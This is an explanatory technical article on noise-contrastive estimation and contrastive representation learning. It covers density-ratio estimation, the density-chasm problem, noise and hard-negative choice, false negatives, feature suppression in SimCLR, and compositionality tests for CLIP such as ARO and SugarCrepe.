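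The loss hardly differs between the two models because a data point affects training in proportion to 1 − D(x) and a noise sample in proportion to D(x), and both quantities are practically zero when the classifier is certain. Samples near the boundary could be used to tell which model is right, but neither set contains any. In 10 dimensions, by contrast, the ideal classifier would mislabel nearly 200 of the 20,000 samples, and many more would be close enough to the boundary to influence the fit.

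*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) calls this the density-chasm problem and reports that it appears in practice when the divergence exceeds about 20 nats.

Rhodes and colleagues isolated the cause with a one-dimensional example. They drew 10,000 data samples from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one millionth, and 10,000 noise samples from one with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier had a single adjustable parameter and could represent the true ratio exactly. They searched a grid of parameter values, so training could not get stuck, but the value with the lowest loss was still far from the true one. Since neither the model nor the optimisation was at fault, the error must have come from chance variation in the finite sample.

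Such a sample contains little information, as a rough calculation shows. The two densities are equal at 5.3 data standard deviations from the centre, and out of 10,000 noise samples, an average of only 0.04 fall closer than that. The nearest noise sample is typically more than 100 data standard deviations from the centre. Many different curves can separate the data from the noise across such a wide gap.

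The divergence in this example is only 13.3 nats, so the threshold of 20 is only a rule of thumb. Adding data reduces the error very slowly. Over the range that Rhodes and colleagues tested, the error fell by the same amount each time they multiplied the sample size by a constant factor. They connect this with earlier theoretical work, in which the number of samples needed to estimate the divergence accurately grows exponentially with the number of nats. For 20 nats, the exponential e^20 is about 485 million.

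### A chain of smaller steps

Rhodes and colleagues' solution is to make the classification harder. They create a series of datasets that change gradually from data to noise, and train a classifier on each neighbouring pair. With distributions p_0 (the data), p_1, and so on up to p_m (the noise), the ratios multiply to give the one they want:

p_0(x)/p_m(x) = p_0(x)/p_1(x) × p_1(x)/p_2(x) × … × p_{m−1}(x)/p_m(x).

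Everything between the two ends cancels, as in a telescoping sum. To make the intermediate datasets, they pair each data point x_0 with a noise sample x_m and mix them as √(1 − α²) x_0 + αx_m, raising α from 0 to 1. In the 100-dimensional example, ten steps that each multiply the variance by about 1.25 have a divergence of only 1.1 nats each. (These don't add up to 65, because each is an average over a different distribution.)

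In the one-dimensional test, the chain gave a better estimate from 100 samples than a single classifier gave from 100,000. In a test with 320-dimensional bell curves, the chain stayed accurate up to 80 nats, while a single classifier became severely inaccurate above 20.

The method also changed which features a network learned. Rhodes and colleagues paired grids of handwritten characters. Each character in the second grid was the next one in the alphabet after the character in the same position in the first. The negatives were mismatched pairs of grids. They then tested whether a linear classifier could read every character from the network's features. When the grids grew from four characters to nine, accuracy fell by 20 to 60 percent for methods that used a single ratio, including the contrastive predictive coding of van den Oord and colleagues. With the chain, accuracy fell by about 3 percent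 and stayed above 97 percent.

The likely reason is that a network can recognise a completely mismatched grid from a few characters without using the rest. In this experiment the chain replaced one character at a time, so neighbouring datasets differed only in whether one particular character matched. For each position, one classifier therefore had to use the character there to tell its two datasets apart.

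Rhodes and colleagues also fitted distributions to images of handwritten digits, starting from three kinds of noise. The copula in the table is a more flexible version of the bell curve, and the flow is a neural network that can generate fairly convincing digits. The figures are estimates of bits per pixel, where lower is better, because nobody can compute the exact values for unnormalised models.

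| Noise | Noise distribution alone | After NCE with one classifier | After the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (bell curve) | 2.01 | 1.99 | 1.35 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.40 | 1.48 | 1.23 |
| Neural flow | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

A single classifier improved little on any of the three, and on this estimate it made the copula worse. The chain improved the simpler kinds most, but the best results still came from the best noise. The chain also needs some tuning. Varying the number of intermediate datasets from 5 to 30 made almost no difference with the copula, but mixing raw pixels instead of the copula's internal variables raised the figure from 1.23 to 1.33. The chain also has a theoretical weakness, because the final estimate applies every classifier to the same input, although each was trained on only one stretch of the chain. Rhodes and colleagues saw no harm from this in their experiments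 but say it needs more study.

### Noise with the right mean and covariance

The Gaussian noise for the digits was fitted to them, so it has the same mean and covariance as the data. This choice is popular because such noise is easy to sample and its density has a simple formula. Lee and colleagues prove that fitted Gaussian noise can fail badly even when the data are very simple.

The data have d independent coordinates, each with mean 0, variance 1 and a density proportional to exp(−x⁴/σ⁴). The density is a single smooth hump, slightly flatter on top than a bell curve and with thinner tails. The noise is N(0, I), which has the same mean and covariance as the data. The model family contains the true distribution, and there are as many noise samples as data samples.

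The proof examines the curvature of the loss at its minimum, which is

½ ∫ [p_data(x) q(x) / (p_data(x) + q(x))] T(x)T(x)ᵀ dx.

Here T(x) lists the fourth powers of the coordinates and a 1 for the normalising constant. The fraction in brackets is never larger than the smaller of the two densities, so only regions where data and noise overlap contribute. A standard measure of overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. For a single coordinate it is about 0.99. For independent coordinates the overlaps multiply, giving about 0.39 in 100 dimensions and 0.00007 in 1,000.

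The curvature of the loss around its minimum shrinks exponentially with the dimension d, so the loss is almost flat there and plain gradient descent barely moves. Rescaling the gradient or using a method that takes account of curvature might fix that. But even at the exact minimum of the loss on n samples, the mean squared error of the estimated parameters is exp(Ω(d))/n for large n. This error grows at least exponentially with d, and a better optimiser can't reduce it.

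The exponential effect can be slow at first, since the exponential factor in the paper's bound on the curvature halves only about every 150 dimensions. Lee and colleagues still saw the effect in simulations with 70 to 120 dimensions and 500 samples of each kind, where the logarithm of the error rose almost linearly. They fitted the models by gradient descent, so the simulations don't separate variance from optimisation error. The divergence in these simulations was only about 2 to 4 nats, which is another reason not to treat 20 nats as a safe limit.

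The KL divergence may be the wrong measure. In *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning*, Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvarinen (2023) worked out NCE's error when the normalising constant is the only unknown. This error depends instead on a divergence based on the harmonic mean of the data and noise densities, which measures the same kind of overlap as the fraction in Lee and colleagues' formula.

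### Giving the noise more weight

In *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no intermediate datasets. They multiply the noise part of the loss by a number M and adjust the score so that the minimum stays in the same place. This works like having M times as many noise samples without drawing them. They call M the noise magnitude, but increasing it does not spread the noise more widely.

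The gradient of this loss adds up, over all x, the difference p_data(x) − p(x; θ) multiplied by the gradient of log φ(x; θ) and by the factor

M / (M + r(x)),

where r(x) is the ratio of the model's current density to the noise density. Maximum likelihood has the same gradient without this factor. When M is 1, the factor is close to zero wherever the model's density is far above that of the noise, and a good model has its highest density where the data are. Increasing M moves the factor towards 1.

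In the earlier example with 10 dimensions, the ratio at a typical data point is about 700. Once the model is nearly right, M = 100 raises the factor from 0.0014 to 0.13. In 100 dimensions, the ratio is around 10²⁸, and the factor stays practically zero for any M of ordinary size. Weighting alone can therefore help when the gap is a few nats, but not when it is 65 nats.

A larger M also has a drawback. Yu and colleagues compare the gradient computed from n samples with the true maximum-likelihood gradient. The squared error due to bias shrinks in proportion to 1/M², but the error due to variance can grow in proportion to M²/n, so they conclude that the best M should grow no faster than √n. The bias here is in the direction of each training step; with unlimited data, every M leads to the same minimum. They also prove that, for a standard class of models, with exact gradients and a large enough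 M, the number of optimisation steps needed does not grow exponentially as data and noise move apart.

Their experiments on images support using a moderate M. They fitted distributions to the internal variables of image generators and measured the quality of the resulting images by Fréchet inception distance, for which lower is better. Most of the improvement over ordinary NCE came from the weight. On photographs of house numbers, ordinary NCE scored 30.7, NCE with M = 100 scored 26.8, and adding a three-step chain lowered the score to 25.6. On high-resolution faces, the corresponding scores were 118.8, 101.7 and 95.7.

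They also used the method to train faster image generators and compared it with systems published as late as 2025. On small ImageNet pictures, the method reached a distance of 1.11 after 10,000 training iterations with M = 50, and 1.28 after 15,000 with M = 1. The best earlier version of the same generator had needed 20,000 iterations to reach 1.11. In these experiments the method included a penalty on large log ratios, which may account for part of the gain.

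### How closely noise should imitate the data

Because distant noise causes so much trouble, common advice is to make the noise as similar to the data as possible. Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022), in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, tested whether this is strictly correct. They looked for the noise that minimises the mean squared error of the estimated parameters, given a fixed total number of data and noise samples. Their analysis assumes a large total, a model family that contains the truth, a known normalising constant and training that reaches the minimum, so it concerns only variance.

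The best noise depends on the Fisher score g(x), the derivative of the model's log density at x with respect to the parameter. It measures how sensitive the density at x is to a small change in that parameter. Chehab and colleagues could solve the problem exactly when noise samples vastly outnumber the data, and also when the noise is already almost identical to the data. For a single parameter, the best noise density in both cases is proportional to

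p_data(x) |g(x)|.

For the mean of a standard bell curve, g(x) = x, so the best noise has a density proportional to |x|e^(−x²/2). It peaks at −1 and 1 and is zero at 0, where shifting the curve slightly barely changes its height.

Chehab and colleagues conjecture that when data vastly outnumber noise samples, all the noise should be placed where p_data(x)g(x)² is largest. For estimating the mean, this quantity is proportional to x²e^(−x²/2), which is largest at x = √2 or −√2. For the variance, it is proportional to (x² − 1)²e^(−x²/2), which is largest at √5 or −√5. Noise at one or two points does not cover the data, so the guarantee no longer applies, and they present this placement only as an approximation for small numbers of noise samples. Their numerical searches agreed with the formulas, and produced noise distributions of broadly similar shape when there were as many noise samples as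 data.

They also searched for the best noise among bell curves only, again with equal numbers of data and noise samples. The best noise for estimating the data's variance had 3.84 times that variance. The best noise for estimating the mean was centred to one side of the data. For estimating the correlation between two variables, noise identical to the data was best only when the variables were uncorrelated.

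So the advice is not strictly correct, but following it does little harm. If the noise has the same distribution as the data, with ν noise samples for each data point, the variance of the estimate is 1 + 1/ν times the lowest that any unbiased method can achieve. With equal numbers of noise samples and data points, that factor is 2, so a better noise distribution could at most halve the variance. For a bell curve with very large ν, the best noise removes about 36 percent of the excess over that minimum when estimating the curve's mean, and about 53 percent when estimating its variance, but the excess is then a tiny part of the total.

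In their 2023 follow-up, Chehab and colleagues conclude that the gain can be modest. The best noise is also harder to sample than the data, and its formula requires the distribution the developer is trying to estimate. When only the normalising constant is unknown, g(x) is the same everywhere and the best noise is the data distribution. A factor of two is minor compared with the exponential penalties for noise that overlaps too little with the data.

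Noise with the same distribution as the data works in NCE only because q is known. With such noise, the ideal score is zero for every x, and the score log φ(x; θ) − c − log q(x) is zero everywhere only if the model is correct. When a network is trained for its features, the score usually contains no such formula, so the network could reach the ideal score by giving the same output for every input. The argument for making noise resemble the data in NCE therefore does not automatically extend to hard negatives for image features.

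## Image features learned by telling pictures apart

An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into an embedding, ideally one from which a simple classifier can tell what the picture shows. Around 2020, researchers learned to train good encoders without labels. They trained a network to match two altered copies of the same photograph from among copies of other photographs. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, the best-known version of this method. Its negatives are the other photographs in the same training batch.

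### One training step

SimCLR takes a batch of N pictures and makes two copies of each. It alters each copy independently by enlarging a randomly chosen part to full size, sometimes mirroring it, distorting the colours and applying some blur. The encoder turns each of the 2N copies into a list of 2,048 numbers, and a small second network, the projection head, turns that list into a list of 128 numbers, called z.

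For each copy, the other copy of the same picture is the positive and the remaining 2(N − 1) copies are negatives. The loss is InfoNCE with the score

s(i, j) = cos(z_i, z_j)/τ.

The cosine lies between −1 and 1, and the temperature τ, a fixed setting, determines how far apart the scores can be. Each training step ends with a gradient step on the loss averaged over all copies. With 8,192 pictures in a batch, each positive has 16,382 negatives. After training, developers discard the projection head and keep the 2,048 numbers.

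Researchers usually judge an encoder by freezing it and training a linear classifier on its output. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the best SimCLR encoder reached 76.5 percent accuracy on this test, as accurate as a standard network trained with labels.

One possible shortcut came from the averages over a group of examples that the encoder uses to rescale its internal values. In ordinary distributed training, each processor computes these averages for its own share of the batch. Both copies of a picture are on the same processor, so the encoder could use traces of the averages, rather than the content of the pictures, to find the match. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues prevented this by computing the averages over all processors together.

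### What the copies hide and what the negatives demand

Suppose a feature such as colour has K equally common values and is independent of everything else in the picture. If both copies keep the value, the positive always matches, while a random negative matches with probability 1/K. A match then multiplies the density ratio by K, which adds log K to the ideal score, or about 2.3 for ten colours. If the alterations replace the colour at random, or if every negative has the same colour as the original, the factor is 1 and colour adds nothing to the score. The alterations therefore determine which features the encoder should ignore, and the negatives determine which of the rest help identify the match.

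Colour was a problem for SimCLR because two parts of one photograph usually have similar colours. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues found that a histogram of pixel intensities was enough to tell pictures apart. Increasing the colour distortion from an eighth of its default strength to full strength raised SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet from 59.6 to 63.2 percent. The same change lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels from 77.0 to 75.7 percent. That network never has to match two parts of a photograph, so it has less to gain from colour distortion.

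Distorting colours helps on ImageNet because colour is a poor guide to most of its categories. It would be a mistake when training an encoder to sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

### Competing features in one picture

Developers can hide a shortcut this way only if they know about it and can alter it without destroying the features they want. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) tested what happens when two features both survive the alterations, using pictures in which each feature could be controlled separately.

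In one experiment, each picture contained two handwritten digits. The first was always 20 pixels wide, and the second ranged from 20 to 80 pixels. After training, a linear classifier was tested on reading a digit of each size on its own. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Width of second digit | Small digit, trained with labels | Small digit, SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | Small digit, SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | Second digit, SimCLR, τ = 0.2 |
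|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| 40 | 99.2 | 96.2 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| 50 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 87.5 | 99.0 |
| 60 | 99.1 | 88.5 | 24.9 | 99.1 |
| 80 | 99.0 | 39.9 | 20.3 | 99.4 |

An untrained network scores about 16.5 percent on the small digit, so at the higher temperature SimCLR had learned almost nothing about it. Researchers call this feature suppression. Random cropping may contribute, because a crop is more likely to miss a small digit than a large one. But SimCLR learned a digit of the same small size well when the other digit was no larger.

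In a second experiment, Chen, Luo and Li overlaid nine copies of a handwritten digit on each ImageNet photograph. They varied the number of different digit images, which changed how well a digit identified its photograph. As they used more digit images, SimCLR's features became better for reading digits and much worse for recognising objects. A network trained with object labels was hardly affected.

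The third experiment gave each picture a random number, stored in extra channels beside the red, green and blue ones and left unaltered in both copies. On small photographs, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the visible picture completely. This is probably because the number alone nearly always identifies the match, so the encoder gains almost nothing from using the photograph. A 15-bit number has 32,768 possible values, so in a batch of 1,024 pictures an average of only 0.03 others share a given picture's number. Larger batches are a poor remedy because every extra bit doubles the batch size needed. Chen, Luo and Li estimate that 30 bits would require more than a billion pictures per batch.

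### Why a low loss does not settle which features survive

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that better training need not make an encoder learn the missing features. With unlimited negatives, the loss separates into two parts. One is small when the two copies of a picture have the same embedding, and the other is small when the embeddings of different pictures spread evenly over a sphere. Suppose that shape and colour each vary continuously and that each is already spread evenly over such a sphere. An encoder that outputs only the shape then minimises both parts, so it has the lowest possible loss even though it discards the colour. The same is true of an encoder that outputs only the colour.

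This is consistent with the rule that the ideal score is the full density ratio, which would use both features, because SimCLR's encoder can't reach that score. Its score can't exceed 1/τ, whereas the density ratio for two copies of one picture can be very large. Several different encoders can be equally good substitutes.

The proof shows only that suppression is possible. To see whether it happens, Robinson, Sun and colleagues trained 33 encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a set of 100,000 images that combine ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. They left out the colour distortion so that the encoders could still use colour. Encoders with a lower loss were better at colour but worse at shape and texture. Among seven encoders trained on photographs with digits printed over them, those with a lower loss were likewise better at reading the digits but worse at recognising the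 objects. To compare encoders trained at different temperatures, the researchers computed every loss at τ = 0.5.

The temperature also affects which features an encoder learns. At a high temperature, the encoders represented colour well but shape and texture badly. Lowering it improved how they represented shape and texture but made colour worse.

A rough calculation for Trifeature shows what an encoder gains by representing all three features. In a batch of 512 pictures, about 51 others share a given picture's colour, but on average only 0.5 share its colour, shape and texture. The first encoder in the table represents only colour and places the ten colours as far apart as possible. The second gives each of the 1,000 combinations its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others.

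| Temperature | Loss using colour only | Loss using all three features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 0.05 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

At τ = 0.5, scores range only from −2 to 2, so even the second encoder can't score the match high enough to outweigh a thousand negatives. Learning two more features lowers the loss by 0.4, compared with 4.1 at the lower temperature. This explains why a model learns shape and texture better at a low temperature, but not why it learns colour less well.

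### Weighting the hardest negatives

Another way to make the task harder is to choose harder negatives. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, replace random negatives with ones drawn from

q(x⁻) ∝ exp(β f(x)·f(x⁻)) p(x⁻),

where x is the picture to match, f(x) is its embedding, p is the ordinary distribution of pictures, and β sets the hardness. They scale the embeddings so that the dot product f(x)·f(x⁻) equals the cosine divided by τ. At β = 0 every picture is equally likely to be a negative.

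Suppose the picture to match shows a car and the batch contains three other pictures, whose cosines with it are 0.9, 0.5 and 0. At τ = 0.5, the dot products are 1.8, 1 and 0. For β = 1, the exponentials are 6.05, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives the weights.

| Negative | Cosine | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Bicycle | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
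| Dog | 0 | 0.10 | 0.004 |

InfoNCE already gives more weight to similar negatives, because the gradient for each one contains the factor exp(f(x)·f(x⁻)). Setting β = 1 squares that factor. In practice, the method reweights the negatives already in the batch instead of drawing new ones, so it adds almost no computation.

With 510 negatives per picture, hard negatives raised accuracy over SimCLR by 7.3 points on STL10, a set of photographs in ten categories, and by 3 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. On CIFAR-10, which has ten, a slight gain disappeared as the number of negatives grew. These scores measure how well the features identify objects, so they don't show which other features became worse.

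On Trifeature, Robinson, Sun and colleagues found that raising β, like lowering the temperature, improved shape and texture but made colour worse. On the photographs with digits, object recognition improved and digit reading declined. They also proved, under the same assumptions as before, that if the negatives always share a feature with the picture to match, every encoder with the lowest possible loss suppresses that feature. For an encoder that relies on colour, the hard negatives are those with similar colours, so when training concentrates on them, colour no longer helps to tell the pictures apart.

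To avoid this trade-off, Robinson, Sun and colleagues train on two versions of the loss at once. One is ordinary InfoNCE. The other moves the positive's embedding slightly away from the original and each negative's slightly towards it, which weakens whatever features the encoder currently relies on. In the formula, this lowers the positive's score by ε/τ and raises each negative's by the same amount. On Trifeature, all three features improved at each of the three temperatures they tried. On ordinary photographs, from a 100-category subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose only slightly, from 80.4 percent to between 80.7 and 81.1, depending on ε.

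### Negatives that keep the texture

Hard negatives share whatever features the encoder is using. Developers who already know which feature they want the encoder to rely on less can build negatives that share that feature. Convolutional networks tend to recognise objects by texture, so Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*, make negatives that keep a picture's texture but lose its meaning. One method synthesises a new image with the same texture. The other samples small patches of the picture, so a negative made from a picture of a cat shows fur but no recognisable cat.

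An encoder that used only texture would give the positive and such a negative about the same score. If the scores are equal, InfoNCE assigns the positive a probability of at most one half, so the loss can't fall below log 2, or about 0.69. To get a lower loss, the encoder has to use something the altered picture has lost, such as the overall shape.

Ge and colleagues found that the two kinds of negative had similar effects, though patches worked slightly better. But both are made by corrupting images, which can leave artefacts such as visible seams between patches.

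### Correcting for false negatives

A random batch usually contains other pictures of the same kind of object. If the van in the example were another photograph of the same model of car, it would be a false negative, and at β = 3 it would receive 91 percent of the weight.

Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, first used labels to confirm that removing false negatives improves the features. They then developed a correction that needs no labels. If a share ρ of all pictures belongs to the same class as x, the distribution of pictures is a mixture,

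p(x′) = ρ p⁺(x′) + (1 − ρ) p⁻(x′),

where p⁺ covers the same class and p⁻ covers all the others. Rearranging gives the distribution of true negatives,

p⁻(x′) = (p(x′) − ρ p⁺(x′)) / (1 − ρ).

InfoNCE needs only the average of e^s over the negatives, so the developer can estimate that average over the batch and subtract the contribution from images in the same class as x. If the same-class share ρ is 0.1, the batch average is 2.0 and the same-class average is 6.0, the corrected average is (2.0 − 0.1 × 6.0)/0.9, or 1.56. Without labels, the same-class average has to be estimated from altered copies of x.

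Robinson, Chuang and colleagues report that this correction scored about 4 points higher than SimCLR on STL10 and 1 point higher on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories, SimCLR scored 53.4 percent, the correction alone 53.7, and the correction with hard negatives 57.0. The correction's smaller gains on datasets with more classes fit the expected share of false negatives, which falls from 10 percent with ten equally common classes to 0.5 percent with 200.

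The correction is only partial, because two copies of one car photograph are more alike than photographs of two different cars. The remaining error matters more with hard negatives. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues found that raising β past some point did not help and could make the features worse. When they used labels to choose true positives from the whole class, accuracy kept rising with β until it levelled off. This supports their explanation that false negatives, rather than hardness itself, cause the damage.

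The share ρ is also a guess. *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) points out that the original correction uses one value for all pictures, although a picture from a common class has more false negatives than one from a rare class. *I-Con* (2025) objects that after the subtraction, the model's outputs no longer form a probability distribution, which makes the method hard to extend to tasks such as clustering. It instead leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and adds uncertainty to the target, so that the target allows for matches other than the known one.

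### Do more negatives hurt?

If some negatives are false, adding more negatives also adds more false ones. Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, argue that this can lower the quality of the features once the number of negatives is comparable to the number of classes, and sometimes before. In their experiments, performance also fell when the number of negatives rose beyond a certain point.

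Ash and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Role of Negatives in Contrastive Representation Learning*, describe a trade-off in choosing the number of negatives. Using more random negatives makes them more likely to include any particular other class, but also more likely to include a false negative, which is a picture of the same class as the original. With ten equally common classes and ten negatives, each of these probabilities is 0.65. With 50 negatives, each is 0.995. On this view, the best number of negatives grows with the number of classes. Their tests on text broadly supported this, but in tests on images the number sometimes made little difference.

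In *Do More Negative Samples Necessarily Hurt in Contrastive Learning?*, Awasthi and colleagues (2022) analyse a setting in which the positive is a random picture from the same class. They find that the representation with the lowest loss does not get worse as the number of negatives grows. The density ratio makes this plausible, because with C equally common classes it is C for a picture of the same class and 0 for any other, however many negatives there are. A false negative is then indistinguishable from a positive, so an encoder can't lower the loss by separating them.

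The two theoretical results are compatible, since one shows that harm can occur and the other describes a setting where it doesn't. Neither setting quite matches SimCLR's, where the positives are copies of the same picture. A SimCLR encoder can tell such a copy from another photograph of the same class, and doing so lowers the loss.

Experiments suggest that the number of negatives matters little once it is large. On CIFAR-10, Chen, Luo and Li increased the batch from 128 pictures to 1,024, which raises the average number of false negatives from about 25 to 205 but leaves their share of all negatives at 10 percent. Accuracy rose from 87.4 to 88.2 percent in short training runs and fell from 93.9 to 93.3 percent in long ones. On ImageNet, quadrupling the batch to 2,048 changed accuracy from 71.0 to 71.3 percent in long runs with a three-layer projection head. Even the smallest CIFAR-10 batch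 has far more negatives than classes, so the results don't show what happens near the proposed threshold.

### Negatives chosen with and without labels

Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025), in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, asked how different an encoder would be if it were trained without false negatives. They trained pairs of networks with the same starting weights, batches and alterations. One network in each pair used SimCLR's loss, and the other never used pictures of the same class as negatives for each other. Both used altered copies of the same picture as positives, so labels affected only the choice of negatives.

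The weights of the two networks diverged, but their embeddings stayed similar. In one comparison, the vectors describing the weights were 85.7 degrees apart, while those describing the embeddings of one class were 27.8 degrees apart. The similarity increased with the number of classes, as expected if false negatives cause the difference. Luthra and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the similarities between pictures can diverge, but it contains the factor e^(2/τ), which is 55 at τ = 0.5 and about 485 million at τ = 0.1, so the proof guarantees little at low temperatures. The experiments suggest that, for a dataset with many balanced classes, random negatives produce nearly the same embeddings as negatives chosen with labels.

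Spreading the embeddings out may not require negatives. Chen, Luo and Li replaced the contrastive part of the loss with a term that makes the embeddings as a whole follow a fixed, spread-out distribution. With a three-layer projection head and long training, accuracy on ImageNet was within about half a percentage point of the original. With these losses, adding random bits to the images still reduced what the model learned about the visible picture. In preliminary tests, the same happened with BYOL, which trains one network to predict another's embedding and uses no negatives.

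Some widely used encoders trained on pictures alone have since dropped negatives. Meta's DINOv2, for example, learns by matching the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself, though a small term in its loss still pushes each embedding away from its nearest neighbour in the batch. Negatives remain central in encoders that learn from pictures and captions together, such as OpenAI's CLIP and Google's SigLIP 2, which use the captions of other pictures in the batch as negatives. Feature suppression also occurs in these encoders. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) links it to the finding that CLIP gives unreasonably similar embeddings to some pictures with different content.

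## Matching pictures to captions with altered captions as negatives

CLIP learns from pictures and their captions from the web. One network turns each picture into an embedding, and a second network does the same for each caption. The score of a pair is the cosine similarity of its two embeddings, multiplied by a scale factor. In a batch of N pairs, CLIP computes all N² scores. The loss is InfoNCE in both directions, so the model is trained to pick each picture's caption from the N captions and each caption's picture from the N pictures.

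With other pictures' captions as negatives, the ideal score of a caption t for a picture i has the same form as word2vec's:

s(i, t) = log p(t|i) − log p(t) + constant.

An ideal CLIP model therefore scores a caption by how much better it fits this picture than other pictures, regardless of how likely the sentence is on its own.

### Why ordinary captions rarely test word order

Suppose the caption is "The horse is eating the grass" and the other captions in the batch describe birthday cakes, trains and kitchens. A model can find the match by treating the caption as an unordered bag of words. Word order matters only if the batch contains another caption with the same words in a different order. If one caption in a million is like that, a batch of 10,000 contains one about 1 percent of the time. A bag-of-words model can't tell the two captions apart, so its loss is then 0.69 instead of nearly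 zero. Learning word order would lower the average loss by only about 0.007, so word order is prone to feature suppression.

In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested models on retrieval, the task of finding a picture's caption or a caption's picture in a collection. When they shuffled the words of every caption in two standard test collections, of 1,000 and 5,000 pictures, most models lost only a little accuracy. The same happened when they cut the pictures into pieces and shuffled those. They argue that because CLIP is trained for retrieval, nothing in its training forces it to learn word order. The evidence is indirect, because they did not train CLIP on shuffled captions, but they cite an earlier experiment in which training on unordered words hardly reduced classification accuracy.

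*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly explains that CLIP has trouble with the word "not" because captions such as "a dog not on the grass" are rare on the web, so the model seldom has to tell a statement from its denial.

### ARO and NegCLIP

To measure the problem, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a test called ARO, for attribution, relation and order. In the 23,937 relation items, the model sees a picture and chooses between two captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". In the 28,748 attribution items, it chooses between captions such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". In the order items, it chooses between a caption and four reordered versions of it. CLIP scored 63 percent on relations and 62 percent on attributes, where guessing would score 50 percent.

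Their remedy, NegCLIP, is a CLIP model trained further on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. For each caption they made a negative by swapping two nouns, adjectives, adverbs or phrases, so that a caption about a horse eating grass beside a zebra drinking water became one about a zebra eating grass beside a horse drinking water. They also added pictures similar to those already in the batch. Because no picture matches the altered captions, they serve as negatives only when the model picks a caption for a picture.

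NegCLIP scored 81 percent on relations and 71 percent on attributes. On the order items made from COCO captions, accuracy rose from 46 to 86 percent. These hard negatives seemed to have taught CLIP to use word order, and NegCLIP lost little on ordinary classification and retrieval.

### Text-only models that beat CLIP

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SUGARCREPE*, tested two blind, text-only models on ARO as baselines. Vera estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other model checks grammar. Each chose the caption it scored higher. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ARO. The CLIP and NegCLIP scores come from the original ARO paper, and the last two columns come from Hsieh and colleagues.

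| ARO test | Chance | CLIP | NegCLIP | Best of 17 CLIP models | Better text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50 | 63 | 81 | 54 | 62 |
| Attributes | 50 | 62 | 71 | 63 | 83 |
| Word order, COCO | 20 | 46 | 86 | 45 | 74 |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 20 | 59 | 91 | 52 | 76 |

(The two papers disagree about CLIP itself. In the rerun, a CLIP model of the same type scored only 51 percent on relations.)

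A text-only model beat all 17 CLIP models on nine of ten tasks across ARO and two similar tests, CREPE and VL-CheckList. The exception was recognising replaced objects in VL-CheckList.

A short calculation shows what the text-only models exploit. Suppose the test offers captions t and t′, and the corruption process is as likely to turn t into t′ as t′ into t. By Bayes' rule, the odds that t is the original are

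p(t|i)/p(t′|i) = [p(t)/p(t′)] × [p(i|t)/p(i|t′)].

The first factor compares how often people write the two captions and does not depend on the picture. If people write "the horse is eating the grass" 10,000 times as often as "the grass is eating the horse", this factor almost determines the answer by itself. CLIP's ideal score omits it because training with ordinary negatives subtracts log p(t). Training on altered captions brings it back, so NegCLIP can lower its loss by learning which sentences are odd, whatever the picture shows.

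NegCLIP could use this shortcut, but that doesn't prove it did. It beat the better text-only model on three of the four tasks, so it may have used the picture as well. However, NegCLIP was trained on swapped captions, so it could have learned to detect them from the text alone better than a general grammar checker can.

### SugarCrepe's fluent negatives

Hsieh and colleagues designed SugarCrepe, a test of 7,512 items, to make the first factor useless. They asked ChatGPT to replace, swap or add an object or attribute, or to replace a relation, while keeping the sentence fluent and sensible. One caption describes a man swinging a tennis racket while a group of people watches. The older rule-based method turned this into "Group swinging tennis racket while man of people watches", whereas ChatGPT wrote "Group of people swinging tennis racket while man watches".

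They then removed false negatives by hand, meaning altered captions that still fit the picture. For example, a caption changed from "a man and a child" to "a man and a girl" can still be correct. Finally, they filtered the items with the two text-only models. For each item, they calculated how much higher the correct caption scored than the altered one on plausibility and on grammar. They then discarded items until each pair of gaps was as common as the pair with the opposite signs. If the correct caption leads by certain amounts in 80 items and trails by the same amounts in 20, the filter discards 60 of the 80.

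After filtering, both text-only models score about 50 percent. The filtering guarantees this result because it used the same two models. Another text-only model might still detect an artefact, and Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have removed every artefact.

The human ratings are independent of the filter. For each type of alteration, a rater compared 100 SugarCrepe negatives with older, rule-based ones. For swaps, the rater found SugarCrepe's caption more sensible in 68 cases, found the rule-based caption more sensible in 4, and saw no difference in 28. For replacements, the numbers were 29, 11 and 60.

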